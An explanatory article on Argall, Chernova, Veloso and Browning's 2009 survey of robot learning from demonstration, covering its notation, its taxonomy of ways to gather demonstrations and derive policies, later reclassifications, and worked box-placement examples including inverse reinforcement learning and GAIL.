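# "A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration" (Argall, Chernova, Veloso and Browning, 2009)

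## What is the survey about, and why was it written?

*A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* is a 2009 review article by Brenna Argall, Sonia Chernova, Manuela Veloso and Brett Browning, all then at Carnegie Mellon University. It covers learning from demonstration (LfD), often called imitation learning. In LfD, a teacher, usually a person, performs a task, a robot records the performance, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into behaviour that the robot can produce by itself. The result is usually a policy, a rule that gives the robot an action for each observation of the world. The survey sorts the research of its time by how researchers gather demonstrations and how they derive a policy from them.

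The journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* published the article online in November 2008 and in print in May 2009 (volume 57, number 5, pages 469–483), so citations may give either year. It is an engineering survey of the choices open to people who build robots that learn from demonstration, and of the limits of the available techniques. In the abstract, Argall and colleagues claim only to offer "the foundations for a structure" in which to categorise the research.

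### Why demonstrate a task instead of programming it

Writing a robot's behaviour by hand is hard, even when the behaviour looks simple. In her doctoral thesis, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback*, Argall (2009) attributes much of this difficulty to the hardware. Sensors are noisy and can give misleading readings, and the same motor command does not always have the same effect. The paths that a mobile robot's motors produce are also hard to model and control with the usual methods because they are so complicated. One of her target robots had to balance while driving, and earlier attempts to write motions for it by conventional means had been tedious and required a lot of expertise.

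Another example is a robot arm that has to pick up a box, carry it to a shelf and put it down. In traditional programming, as *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros et al., 2020) describes it, the programmer spells out the whole sequence of movements. Motion-planning software can compute the detailed path, but somebody still has to enter the goal and the points to pass through on the way. They have to be entered again when the surroundings change, because the gripper will miss the box if the table has moved ten centimetres.

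Reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error, doesn't need a script but does need a reward function, which scores how good each state or action is. For the box, a reward for "box on shelf" is easy to write, but an arm that throws the box onto the shelf would also earn the full reward. Ravichandar and colleagues find LfD most compelling in cases like this, where the right behaviour is hard to script or to define as a quantity to maximise, but someone can demonstrate it. In an earlier work, *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2008), Billard, Calinon and colleagues argue that examples also speed up learning. A good example gives the learner a place to start its search, and a bad one rules out part of the space it would otherwise have to explore.

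There is also a social argument, which Argall makes on her research page, *Learning Robot Motion Control*. She complains that experts spend much of their time on details such as tuning parameters, and that people outside robotics cannot develop robot behaviours at all. She believes this limits both how much the field produces and the direction it takes, since only engineers decide what robots learn to do. *Learning robot motion control with demonstration and advice-operators* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2008) argues more practically that, as robots become more common, more people who are not roboticists will need tools for developing policies.

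It is less clear how far LfD had met that need by 2009. Chernova (2012), in the encyclopedia entry *Robot Learning from Demonstration*, writes that the methods are "intended" to be easier and faster than programming and to require no programming knowledge of the teacher. But in the system that Chernova (2009) built for her doctorate, described in *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, the first step of teaching is to write an XML configuration file that gives the robot's connection details and selects the sensor features and actions relevant to the task. Choosing those features takes some expertise, although the teacher then only has to pick actions from a screen.

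### The problem in symbols

The survey states the learning problem formally. An online summary from Eindhoven University of Technology, *A summary of “A Survey of Robot Learning From Demonstration”*, reproduces the notation and illustrates it with a version of the box task in which the robot picks up, moves and places a box. The details of the arm below only illustrate the symbols.

The world has a set of states S. Each state s specifies everything that matters to the task: the angle of each arm joint, whether the gripper is open, and the box's position and weight. The robot has a set of actions A, which can be coarse ("pick up the box") or fine ("turn the elbow by one degree"). The notation is the same for both.

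A transition function connects the two:

T(s′ | s, a): S × A × S → [0, 1]

T gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. For example, if the open gripper is around the box and the action is "close", the gripper might end up holding the box firmly nine times out of ten and letting it slip out otherwise. T is then 0.9 for the first outcome and 0.1 for the second. For any given state and action, the probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities account mathematically for the unreliable motors in Argall's thesis.

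A second function, M: S → Z, represents the robot's noisy and partial sensors by mapping the true state s to an observation z. The robot has access to z but not directly to s. With a camera and joint sensors, z contains the joint angles and the visible position of the box but not its weight, so a full box and an empty one can produce the same observation. If M is the identity, the robot observes the state itself. Chernova notes that a robot usually does not know its complete state but, for convenience, uses "state" to mean whatever the robot can observe. Her "state-action pairs" are therefore observation-action pairs in the survey's notation, and much of the literature uses "state" in the same way.

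A policy is a function

π: Z → A

from observations to actions. The limits of M carry over to it directly. If the full and the empty box look alike, the policy has to lift them alike.

What the robot has to learn from is a dataset D of demonstrations. Demonstration number j is a series of pairs,

d_j = {(z_j^i, a_j^i)}, i = 0, …, k_j

where i counts the steps. For the box, a short one could have five pairs:

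| Step i | Observation z | Action a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gripper open, above the box on the table | lower the arm |
| 1 | gripper open, around the box on the table | close the gripper |
| 2 | box in the gripper, at the table | carry it to the shelf |
| 3 | box in the gripper, above the shelf | lower the arm |
| 4 | box in the gripper, resting on the shelf | open the gripper |

After step 4 the gripper is open and around the box, just as it was at step 1. A policy of the form Z → A has no memory of what the arm has already done, so unless the observation distinguishes the shelf from the table, the policy will close the gripper again, and the arm will never let go of the box for long. What goes into z can therefore determine whether a task is learnable. In Chernova's system, the teacher chooses this in the configuration file.

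The learner must find a policy π that reproduces the teacher's behaviour, and the hard part is doing so for observations that are not in the demonstration set D. An arm with six joints, each measured to one part in a hundred, has 100⁶, or a trillion, configurations, even without counting the possible positions of the box. Chernova notes that most real domains have too many states for it to be practical to demonstrate the right action in every one. The demonstrations therefore cover only a sample of the states, and the policy has to generalise from it.

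The demonstration dataset D also contains no rewards and no transition function T. It records only single outcomes of single actions. A researcher can fit the policy π directly to the observation-action pairs without either, estimate T and add a reward function, or extract a plan, which is a sequence of actions with conditions attached.

### Two phases

The survey classifies systems by how they gather examples and how they derive a policy from them. Chernova describes the basis for this division in the related-work chapter of her thesis, which presents part of the survey's organisation. In all the existing systems, she writes, a teacher demonstrates the behaviour, and a learner receives a set of demonstrations and derives a policy. The systems differ in how they handle each half of this process, which she calls data gathering and policy learning. The survey's abstract has the same division,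 with ways of gathering examples that range "from teleoperation to imitation" and ways of deriving a policy that include matching functions, dynamics models and plans.

The division is useful because the first half produces a dataset and the second half learns from it. Once recordings from a joystick or a camera pointed at a human hand have been converted to pairs (z, a), the same learning algorithm can in principle use either. A reader can then compare two papers on the half where they differ. The phases need not happen one after the other, though. In Chernova's own system, the robot starts acting early and stops to request another demonstration when it is unsure, so gathering and learning alternate until the policy is finished.

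### The authors, and the surveys before theirs

Argall and Chernova were doctoral students when they wrote the survey, and both completed theses on learning from demonstration in March 2009, two months before it appeared in print. They were labmates, and Veloso was Chernova's adviser. Browning had written with Argall and Veloso on robot motion control. The survey classifies a field in which the group had developed its own methods, mostly for improving a policy after the first demonstrations.

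Ravichandar and colleagues name Stefan Schaal's *Is imitation learning the route to humanoid robots?* (1999) as the first survey of the field. It concentrated on imitation and on skills that consist of following a trajectory. Before the 2009 survey, Aude Billard and her co-authors had also covered the field more broadly, including the interaction between person and robot, and had organised it around four questions a robot would have to solve to imitate well: how, what, when and whom to imitate. Argall and colleagues supplied a taxonomy, which is less ambitious but perhaps more practical, since a reader can use it to classify an unfamiliar paper by its kind of demonstration and kind of learning. Members of the two groups later worked together. Argall's *Publications* lists research from a postdoctoral period at EPFL, the Swiss university where Billard works, including a paper with her, and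 Chernova and Billard both co-wrote the 2020 review.

The field had several surveys but still no settled name. In the literature, Chernova found the terms learning by demonstration, learning from demonstration, programming by demonstration, learning by showing, learning by watching, learning from observation, behavioural cloning, imitation and mimicry. Researchers had borrowed some of these loosely from other sciences, and she considers their use across articles often inconsistent or contradictory. She chooses "learning from demonstration" for every method that derives a policy from demonstrated data. The survey uses the same name for the whole field, and its abstract uses "imitation" only for one end of the range of ways to gather examples.

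The field's terminology remained inconsistent. To chart the field's growth from 2008 to 2018, Ravichandar and colleagues had to search Google Scholar for four different sets of phrases, among them "programming by demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning". Their review describes "imitation learning" as a popular phrase for the whole field and, a few pages later, as a common name for the narrower case in which the robot only watches. The meaning of "behavioural cloning" has also changed. Chernova listed it as a name for the field, but most authors now use it for one particular method, supervised learning of a policy from demonstrations.

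### How later papers cite it

Brenna Argall's page on Rankless, a citation index, lists about 3,900 citations across her 58 indexed papers. The survey's own count in that index can't be higher than this total.

Three papers from 2026 illustrate how the survey is cited. *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, a survey of reusable building blocks for robot motion, cites it for the definition of LfD as the transfer of skills from a human teacher to a machine. *Human-to-Robot Interaction*, by Canh, Tran and colleagues, describes a system that learns from video to reach for, pick up, move and put down objects. It cites the survey for the general promise that robots can acquire policies from a teacher's examples "without tedious programming". The next sentence of its introduction divides LfD into gathering examples and deriving a policy, without a citation. *HOST*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, presents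 a robot system that learns a new manipulation task from a single human video in 29 seconds on average and then succeeds in 62% of attempts. It cites the survey once, in an appendix, for the statement that teaching robots human motor skills is a long-standing objective.

None of the three relies on the survey for a method or a result. They cite it as a standard reference, to say what the field is and that it has been around for a while. A draft textbook, *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, cites it more specifically for a detailed discussion of robots that learn fixed trajectories, which the textbook classifies as learning "without generalization". That description is narrow, because the survey formally defines the problem as learning a policy over all observations. Citations like these are good evidence that people know the survey, but rather weak evidence that they use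 its categories to sort their own work.

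## How does the survey classify ways of demonstrating a task?

A learning algorithm needs pairs of observations and actions that the robot itself could sense and perform. A person carrying a box to a shelf doesn't produce such pairs, because she sees the box with her eyes rather than the robot's camera and holds it with fingers rather than a gripper. The correspondence problem is the difficulty of translating what a teacher senses and does into what the robot can sense and do. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, treat it as central to the field. Any mistake in the translation ends up in the training data, and even a very good learning algorithm will reproduce it.

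### The two mappings

The survey divides the translation from teacher to robot into two steps. The first, from the teacher to the recording, is the record mapping. As Geiger, Hofmann and Schölkopf (2016) explain in *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents*, it concerns which aspects of the demonstration the recording captures. The second, from the recording to the robot, is the embodiment mapping. It concerns whether the robot can use the recorded actions directly and would observe much the same things when it does, or whether someone has to transform the recording first.

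In symbols, suppose the teacher experiences the pair (z, a). The dataset then holds g_R(z, a), where g_R is the record mapping, and the robot learns from g_E(g_R(z, a)), where g_E is the embodiment mapping. If a step needs no translation, its function is the identity, I, which leaves the pair as it was. Each mapping either is the identity or isn't, which gives four combinations:

| | The robot can use the recording as it is (embodiment mapping = I) | The recording needs translating for the robot (g_E) |
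|---|---|---|
| The recording holds what the teacher experienced (record mapping = I) | Teleoperation | Sensors on the teacher |
| The recording holds something else (g_R) | Shadowing | External observation |

Later papers confirm most of this table. *A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration* (Billing and Hellström, 2010) uses the survey's terms to describe teleoperation as "a direct record mapping and no embodiment mapping". *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) cites the survey for distinguishing teleoperation from shadowing by whether actions are recorded directly. *The BesMan Learning Platform for Automated Robot Skill Learning* (Gutzeit, Fabisch and colleagues, 2018) tracks a person with external cameras and has to define both mappings, as the table indicates for external observation. The remaining cell is for sensors on the teacher. A sensor suit records the teacher's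 joints directly, but an embodiment mapping is still needed because the joints are a human's.

The Eindhoven summary, *A summary of “A Survey of Robot Learning From Demonstration”*, differs from the survey by treating sensors on the teacher and external observation as two ways of shadowing. This is probably a slip, because the same passage defines shadowing as the robot recording with its own sensors, while sensors on the teacher record the teacher. Chernova and Thomaz also distinguish shadowing, in which the robot moves along with the teacher, from observation, in which it doesn't.

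### One box, four recordings

The box task shows what each cell involves in practice.

In teleoperation, the teacher steers the arm with a joystick while the robot logs its camera images, its joint angles and the commands it receives, so none of the data has to be converted for the robot to use. But the teacher may see things that the robot's camera doesn't. If she stands in the room and steers around an obstacle hidden from the camera, the dataset will contain a swerve with no cause visible in the images. Chernova and Thomaz mention systems in which the teacher looks only at a screen showing the robot's camera feed. Strictly speaking, the record mapping for observations is the identity only in systems like these.

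In shadowing, the teacher carries a box to a shelf with her own arm, and the robot copies her movement in real time with a second box. The robot's sensors record its own movements, so every pair in the dataset is one that this robot has produced. But if the tracking lags and the gripper closes late, the recording contains a late grasp that the teacher never made. Unlike teleoperation, shadowing needs a component that tracks the teacher and makes the robot follow her movements.

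In the sensors-on-teacher approach, the teacher wears a suit and gloves that log the angles of her shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingers. The recording is accurate, but the robot can't execute it until somebody decides how her elbow angle maps to an arm with different joints, and which finger positions count as "gripper closed".

External observation needs both translations. A camera films the teacher, software estimates the position of her arm and hand from the images, and another step converts the estimate into robot motion. Her hand tends to hide the box just as she grasps it, which is when the estimate matters most. Ravichandar and colleagues list occlusion, rapid movement and sensor noise among the difficulties of this approach.

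### What the embodiment mapping has to do

Chernova and Thomaz describe an example of the mismatch between a teacher's body and a robot's. Ijspeert and colleagues dressed a teacher in a Sarcos SenSuit, which recorded 35 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements) simultaneously. They used the recorded angles to teach a humanoid robot to drum, reach, draw patterns and swing a tennis racket. The humanoid had only 30 degrees of freedom, so g_E cannot be the identity. Any continuous mapping from 35 joint angles to 30 must also send some different human postures to the same robot posture. Matching the joints one by one wouldn't be enough either, because the same angles put the racket in a different place when the limbs differ in length.

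Demonstrations that use a motion-capture suit can also fall outside this category. Chernova and Thomaz also show a person in an Xsens motion-capture suit controlling the whole body of a small Nao humanoid, and they classify this as shadowing. The category depends on whose sensors record the data, and in this case the Nao's own sensors record it.

How much work g_E can involve is clearest in the system that Gutzeit and colleagues built to teach a robot arm to throw a ball. Their record mapping is fairly simple. Cameras track markers on the teacher's shoulder, elbow, hand and back, and software converts the marker positions into the position and orientation of the hand relative to the back. The embodiment mapping takes three steps:

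1. An optimiser chooses where to place the teacher's frame of reference on the robot, so that the arm can reach every point of the throw without sudden changes of joint angle.
2. The system stretches the movement in space and time to stay within the arm's limits.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the result, using a reward for where the ball goes.

The last step is needed because a movement the robot can execute may still fail at the task. The arm has a scoop where the teacher has a hand, and slowing the throw to a speed the joints can manage may leave the ball in the scoop. So the mapping may need to include knowledge of the task as well as of the two bodies. Geiger and colleagues object to building this mapping by hand for every robot. They want self-driving cars with different hardware to learn from each other's accidents, and propose inferring the mapping partly from the vehicles' specifications.

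### How the authors regrouped the methods

Argall, Chernova, Veloso and Browning did not follow the table in their later work, and Chernova had already simplified it in her 2009 thesis.

| Way of demonstrating | Survey (2009) | Thesis (2009) | Book (2014) | Review (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with a joystick | teleoperation | experience | doing | teleoperation |
| Moving the robot's arm by hand | disputed | experience | doing | kinesthetic teaching |
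| Robot copies the teacher live | shadowing | experience | doing | no category of its own |
| Suit on the teacher | sensors on the teacher | observation | observation | passive observation |
| Camera facing the teacher | external observation | observation | observation | passive observation |

Chernova's thesis keeps only the embodiment question. In learning from experience, the robot goes through the task with its own body, and in learning from observation it watches. The correspondence problem therefore arises only in learning from observation. This also puts a sensor suit and a camera in the same category, even though only the camera needs vision software to find out what the teacher did. Chernova says that shadowing, which she calls "teacher following", combines elements of both categories because the robot has to observe the teacher to follow, but she places it under experience because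 the robot senses and acts for itself.

The 2014 book makes the same distinction between doing and observing and adds critique, in which the robot practises and the teacher rates what it does. The record mapping does not apply to critique, since the teacher performs no actions to record. The book also describes systems that fit the two mappings badly for a related reason. Some track only the objects that the teacher moves, and others learn from a route that she draws on a map. Tracking only the box, for example, would record its path without the arm, so the dataset would have observations but no actions.

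The 2020 review, which Chernova wrote with Ravichandar and others, divides demonstrations into kinesthetic teaching, teleoperation and passive observation. It rates them on how easy they are for the teacher, whether they work for robots with many joints, and how easily the data map onto the robot. Each does well on two of the three. Kinesthetic teaching, such as moving an arm by hand, is easy and needs little mapping, but it is awkward for a robotic hand or a legged robot. Teleoperation works for complicated robots and from a distance, but it requires an interface and sometimes a lot of practice. Passive observation needs almost no training and can handle many joints, but the mapping still has to be worked out.

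The review's three categories are more useful than the 2009 table for someone choosing equipment, but they are less tidy as a classification. Kinesthetic teaching and teleoperation differ in what the teacher touches, while passive observation differs from both in whose body does the task. Shadowing has no obvious place. Both schemes are still in use. *ATG-MoE* (2026), a paper on teaching assembly skills, sorts demonstrations into the review's three categories, while Li, Cui and Sadigh start from the survey's distinction between teleoperation and shadowing.

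### Is kinesthetic teaching teleoperation or shadowing?

Chernova and Thomaz treat kinesthetic teaching as a variant of teleoperation. The robot's sensors record the movements of its own joints, which largely removes the correspondence problem. Li and colleagues classify kinesthetic teaching as shadowing because the robot's controller is switched off while the teacher moves the arm, so the recording contains positions but no commands. The robot has to replay the movement to get the commands.

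The disagreement comes down to what counts as an action. If an action is a joint position, the recording is direct. If it is a command to the controller, something is missing, and pressing down on an object shows what. During replay, Li and colleagues compute the command as

a_t = p_t(demo) − p_t

the difference between the recorded position of the gripper and its present one. When the teacher pushes down on a soap dispenser, the gripper barely moves beyond the point of contact, however hard she pushes. The difference is then close to zero, and the robot touches the dispenser without pressing it. A force sensor would solve this, but they didn't have one, so they replayed the movement again with an added correction for the error of the first attempt.

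Their experiment measured how much the choice of method matters by comparing kinesthetic teaching, a virtual-reality (VR) controller and a spacemouse, a small device that commands the gripper's motion in six directions. One person, who had practised each method equally, used a seven-jointed Franka arm to give 100 demonstrations per method for each of three tasks: opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing a sanitiser dispenser. The researchers trained the same type of policy on each dataset and tested it 20 times.

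Kinesthetic data produced the best policies for the drawer and the glass. For the dispenser, it produced worse policies than teleoperation data did, because the correction made the recorded commands jerky. In a separate study, 12 students needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching (p = 0.038) and found it less frustrating, though physically harder. Most would still choose teleoperation to collect data on a large scale.

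Li and colleagues then mixed kinesthetic and VR data for the drawer and the glass, and report success rates 20% higher on average than with a single method. For the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations gave 75% success, five points more than 100 kinesthetic ones. With 20 tests per policy, five points is one test, so this is very weak evidence that mixing helps. The dispenser result is more convincing because it has a clear physical cause.

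Other current devices also combine features of teleoperation and shadowing. In puppeteering, the teacher moves one robot by hand and an identical twin follows. She feels the joint limits as in kinesthetic teaching, but the first robot's positions serve as commands for the second, so no replay is necessary. *Social Humanoid* (2026) presents "shadow teleoperation", in which a G1 humanoid copies an operator's whole body. A neural network translates each human pose into a code shared by the two bodies and then into a robot pose. The joints end up an average of 2.79 cm from where they should be, compared with 12.52 cm without the parts of the training that align the bodies. If the robot logs its own sensors while it copies, this is shadowing in the 2009 sense, and those distances measure the distortion from the record mapping.

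### Hand-held grippers and human video

Most large robot datasets still come from teleoperation, which requires a robot for every hour of recording. Hand-held grippers let the teacher record demonstrations without one. The teacher uses a robot-style gripper with a camera mounted on it to pick up the box, carry it to the shelf and let go, while the device records its own path, opening and view. This best matches the survey's category of sensors on the teacher, because the teacher carries the instruments. It is neither teleoperation nor shadowing, because no robot is present.

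It is unusual in that cell, however, because its design removes much of the embodiment mapping in advance. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes how such devices match the tool and the camera position to the robot's. The rest of the body still differs, and a person can easily move a gripper to places, or at speeds, that the robot's arm can't manage. For a robot that uses its whole body, *Pixel-UMI* therefore still converts the recorded motion to the robot's joints, taking account of the surroundings, and corrects for delays. The survey's yes-or-no question about the embodiment mapping is too coarse here, because much of the engineering effort goes into reducing the differences that g_E must correct.

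In *SEED-UMI* (2026), the person and the robot use the same exoskeleton, a frame worn on the hand that measures the finger joints, but the readings still don't transfer directly. The system has to learn a function from the exoskeleton's current and recent readings to the robot's joint positions. It then replays each demonstration on the robot and uses the new readings to refine that function. The advantage over teleoperation is that people feel the object themselves, so they are less likely to crush it.

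Ordinary video, at the opposite extreme, is plentiful but needs both mappings. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Although the teacher wears the camera, this is closer to external observation than to a sensor suit, because software has to estimate the hand's position from the images. That estimate, 21 points per hand, is the record mapping. For the embodiment mapping, an optimiser converts the points into joint angles within the limits of a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The system describes arm motion only by the wrist's movement relative to its starting position, which means the same thing for a person and a robot.

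The material includes 829 hours of more precise recordings, which Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected for *EgoDex* with Apple's Vision Pro headset. The headset's calibrated cameras track every finger joint during the recording. Zheng and colleagues then added about 50 hours of people wearing gloves and wrist trackers, and 4 hours of teleoperated robot data on the same 344 tasks. EgoScale therefore uses data from three of the survey's four cells, with far less from the cells whose data need less translation.

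Pretraining on the human video and then training on this matched set raised the average success rate by 54% over the same model without pretraining, across five tasks that included sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe. The error in predicting human hand movements also fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of hours of video. The fit is almost perfect, but it rests on only five dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Performance on the real robot improved over the same range, which is better evidence that the translation preserves something useful. Robot demonstrations were still necessary. Zheng and colleagues used 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each of the five main tasks, except rolling up a shirt, for which they used 20.

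## How does a robot turn demonstrations into behaviour?

Once translated for the robot, the recordings consist of pairs of observations and actions. "A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration" describes three ways to derive behaviour from these pairs: mapping functions (which go directly from observations to actions), system models and plans.

### Mapping functions

When the robot chooses from a fixed list of actions, learning a mapping function is a classification problem. One of the simplest methods is nearest neighbour, in which the robot finds the recorded observation closest to its present one and repeats the action that went with it. Suppose the robot in the box task observes two distances in centimetres: how far its gripper is to the side of the box, and how far above the gripping point. The dataset has three pairs:

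| Observation (sideways, height) | Action |
|---|---|
| (10, 20) | move sideways |
| (0, 20) | lower the arm |
| (0, 0) | close the gripper |

At (1, 15), the distances to the three recorded observations are √(9² + 5²) = 10.3, √(1² + 5²) = 5.1 and √(1² + 15²) = 15.0. The second observation is nearest, so the arm moves down, which is correct. But once the arm drops below 10 cm, the third observation is nearest and the gripper closes on air. With one more demonstrated pair, "lower the arm" at (0, 4), the gripper would not close until the arm dropped below 2 cm.

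When the action is a number, such as a speed or an angle, the problem is regression. If the teacher lowered the arm at 10 cm/s from a height of 20 cm and at 4 cm/s from 8 cm, the robot can average the two speeds at 11 cm, giving the closer example more weight. If the weights are inversely proportional to the distances from 11 cm (9 cm and 3 cm), the speed is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 cm/s. "A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration" lists more elaborate methods for both classification, such as Bayesian networks, and regression, such as locally weighted regression.

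These methods commonly assume that each state has a single best action. Put a vase between the table and the shelf, and the assumption fails. Half the time the teacher steers 30° to the left of it (−30) and half the time 30° to the right (+30). If the robot always steers at angle a, its average squared error is

½(a + 30)² + ½(a − 30)² = a² + 900

The error is smallest at a = 0, which sends the robot straight into the vase. Either of the teacher's choices would have twice that error, so reducing the error further in training makes the collision more certain. Ravichandar and colleagues use a similar example to argue for stochastic policies, which learn a distribution over actions and sample from it. A classifier wouldn't average "left" and "right", but it might alternate between them on the way to the vase. Chernova's system looks for regions where the demonstrations conflict and represents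 the choice explicitly as an "option class" of several acceptable actions.

Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, call this route behavioural cloning.

### System models

In the system-model route, the robot learns the transition function T and uses it to predict what its actions will do. A reward function scores the results. The robot then looks for the policy that gives each state the highest value, meaning the total reward it can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

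V(s) = E[r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, each step of delay takes 10% off a reward.

Say the reward is 1 when the box stands released on the shelf, which ends the task, and 0 before that. When the arm is holding the box at the table, it still has to carry, lower and release it, so the value of that state is 0.9³ = 0.729. One step earlier, the gripper is open around the box, and closing it works nine times out of ten. If the box slips, the arm can try again from the same state, so

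V = 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × V)

which gives V = 0.649. Now suppose the arm also has a careful grip that never slips but takes two steps. Its value is 0.9² × 0.729 = 0.590, so the quick grip is better, even if the teacher always used the careful one. A mapping function would have copied her. Chernova considers this the main benefit of combining demonstration with exploration: the robot can outperform its teacher. But exploring costs time and can be hard on the hardware.

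Even when a programmer writes the reward, as in this example, demonstrations can help by giving the robot initial estimates of the values or of T. They also help when the reward is zero almost everywhere, since an arm moving at random will hardly ever put a box on a shelf. Chernova describes a method in which the teacher first takes the robot through the task so that it encounters the reward at least once.

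Demonstrations can also supply the reward function, through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Chernova mentions this as one way to use demonstrations within the system-model approach, and IRL has no other place in her version of the survey's scheme. IRL provides one component of a system-model method, and the rest of the method is reinforcement learning.

### Inferring the reward

IRL assumes that the teacher behaves at least approximately optimally for some reward function that the robot doesn't know. According to Osa and colleagues, many methods express this reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation. They start with guessed weights and use reinforcement learning to find a good policy for the resulting reward. They then compare how often the policy and the teacher produce each feature, adjust the weights, and repeat the process until the frequencies match.

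Two features are enough to show the difficulty in the box example. The first is whether the box ends up on the shelf, which has weight w₁. The second is how hard it lands, from 0 for a gentle landing to 1 for a throw, which has penalty w₂.

| Behaviour | On the shelf | Impact | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place it gently (the demonstration) | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| Throw it | 1 | 1 | w₁ − w₂ |
| Leave it on the table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

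Gentle placement is best whenever both weights are positive, so w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 5 fit the demonstration as well as w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 100. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because then no behaviour is better than the teacher's.

The ambiguity matters in practice when the situation changes. Suppose a new shelf has a raised edge that makes an impact of 0.2 unavoidable. With the first pair of weights, the reward for placing the box is 10 − 1 = 9, so the arm places it. With the second, the reward is 1 − 20 = −19, so the arm leaves the box on the table. The demonstrations fit both pairs equally well, so IRL methods need an additional rule to choose between them.

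Maximum-margin methods choose the weights that put the demonstrated behaviour as far ahead of its closest competitor as possible. The weights need a size limit, since doubling them would double the margin. If w₁² + w₂² = 1, gentle placement scores w₂ more than throwing the box and w₁ more than leaving it. The smaller of these two margins is largest when both weights are 0.71. The arm then accepts the new shelf, because 0.71 − 0.14 is still positive. A well-known version, maximum margin planning, also uses a loss function to require a bigger margin over some alternatives than over others. According to Osa and colleagues, the approach works well when one reward function is clearly better than the rest.

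Maximum-entropy methods allow for a teacher who varies. In a world without chance, they give each complete behaviour τ a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

p(τ) ∝ exp(w₁ · shelf(τ) − w₂ · impact(τ))

For example, in ten demonstrations with the vase in place, the teacher might put the box down gently eight times, throw it once and forget it once. The average is then 0.9 for "on the shelf" and 0.1 for impact. Many distributions have these averages, including one in which the arm always passes the vase on the left. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread. This assigns a probability of 0.4 to a gentle placement by the left, 0.4 to one by the right and 0.1 to each mistake. The corresponding weights are w₁ = w₂ = ln 4, about 1.39. The distribution includes both routes around the vase, so the arm never has to average them.

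If chance affects the outcome, this basic version is biased, because it partly attributes luck to the teacher's choices. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, corrects this by letting each action depend only on what has happened so far. Osa and colleagues found that maximum entropy had become the dominant choice by 2018. Whichever rule an engineer picks, the rejected rewards still fit the demonstrations, and a bad rule may make the robot behave wrongly in a new situation. IRL also takes a lot of computation, since it usually runs reinforcement learning inside the loop, and it needs either a known T or many trial runs.

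### Plans

A plan describes the task in larger steps. Each action has pre-conditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and post-conditions, which hold afterwards. In *Teaching Sequential Tasks with Repetition through Demonstration* (2008), Veeraraghavan and Veloso taught a Sony QRIO humanoid to clear coloured balls from a table into a basket. The robot already had programs for searching, picking up, carrying and dropping, but it had to learn their order and which objects they applied to. The teacher held up a coloured card to select an action and pointed out the object with a laser.

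Before and after each action, the robot used its camera to check a few statements, such as whether it was holding a ball, whether it was close to the basket and whether one object was inside another. It then compared instances of the same action, treating whatever was true before every instance as a pre-condition and whatever became true after every instance as an effect. For "drop", the robot learned that it must be holding the ball and be close to the basket, and that afterwards the ball is in the basket.

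The same comparison works for putting the box on the shelf. If "holding the box" and "near the shelf" are true both times, but "cup on the table" is true only the first time, the robot learns that the cup isn't required. Had the cup been there both times, the robot would have learned that it needs a cup on the table to put down a box. Veeraraghavan and Veloso's short list of statements makes such mistakes less likely, but someone has to choose the statements well.

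The conditions also explain the order of the steps, because carrying a ball requires holding it, which is the result of picking it up. When the robot found the same sequence repeated for different balls, with no constraint linking one ball to the next, it replaced the repetitions with a loop, so the resulting plan can clear any number of balls. Chernova counts the training as two demonstrations, while the example in the paper is a single session with two balls, one after the other. Either way, this is very little data, and the experiment only showed that the method was feasible, with lighting and camera views arranged so that the robot could recognise everything.

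### Classifying methods by what they learn

In their 2020 review, Ravichandar and colleagues replaced the three routes with three learning outcomes: a policy, a cost or reward function, and a plan. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.)

| Method | 2009 scheme | 2020 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Fit actions to observations | mapping function | policy |
| Learn T and use a hand-written reward | system model | no class of its own |
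| Infer the reward (IRL) | part of the system-model route | cost or reward |
| Learn pre- and post-conditions | plan | plan |

This makes reward learning its own class and the system model only a technical choice, since some IRL methods use a model and others only sample trial runs. The change makes sense because a reward, unlike a policy, describes the aim of a task, and another robot with different motors can reuse it. Osa and colleagues use only two main classes, behavioural cloning and IRL, and put plan learning inside the first. They advise choosing whichever describes the behaviour more compactly, which is often IRL when the behaviour involves planning far ahead.

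Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016, trains two neural networks against each other and fits none of these schemes well. One network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the teacher's observation-action pairs from the robot's. The other is the policy, which reinforcement learning adjusts so that the discriminator classifies the robot's pairs as the teacher's. If the arm throws the box, the discriminator can easily identify the pairs as the robot's, so throwing gets a low reward and becomes rarer.

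GAIL produces a policy, as mapping-function methods do, but the robot has to practise with a score derived from demonstrations, as in IRL. It doesn't need a learned transition function T. Ravichandar and colleagues classify it as policy learning because it doesn't learn a reward function, yet they also cite it among the IRL methods. Osa and colleagues list it under behavioural cloning in one table and under IRL in another. "Policy" is probably the better label if methods are classified by what they produce. When training succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so every state-action pair gets the same score, which is useless as a reward for another robot.

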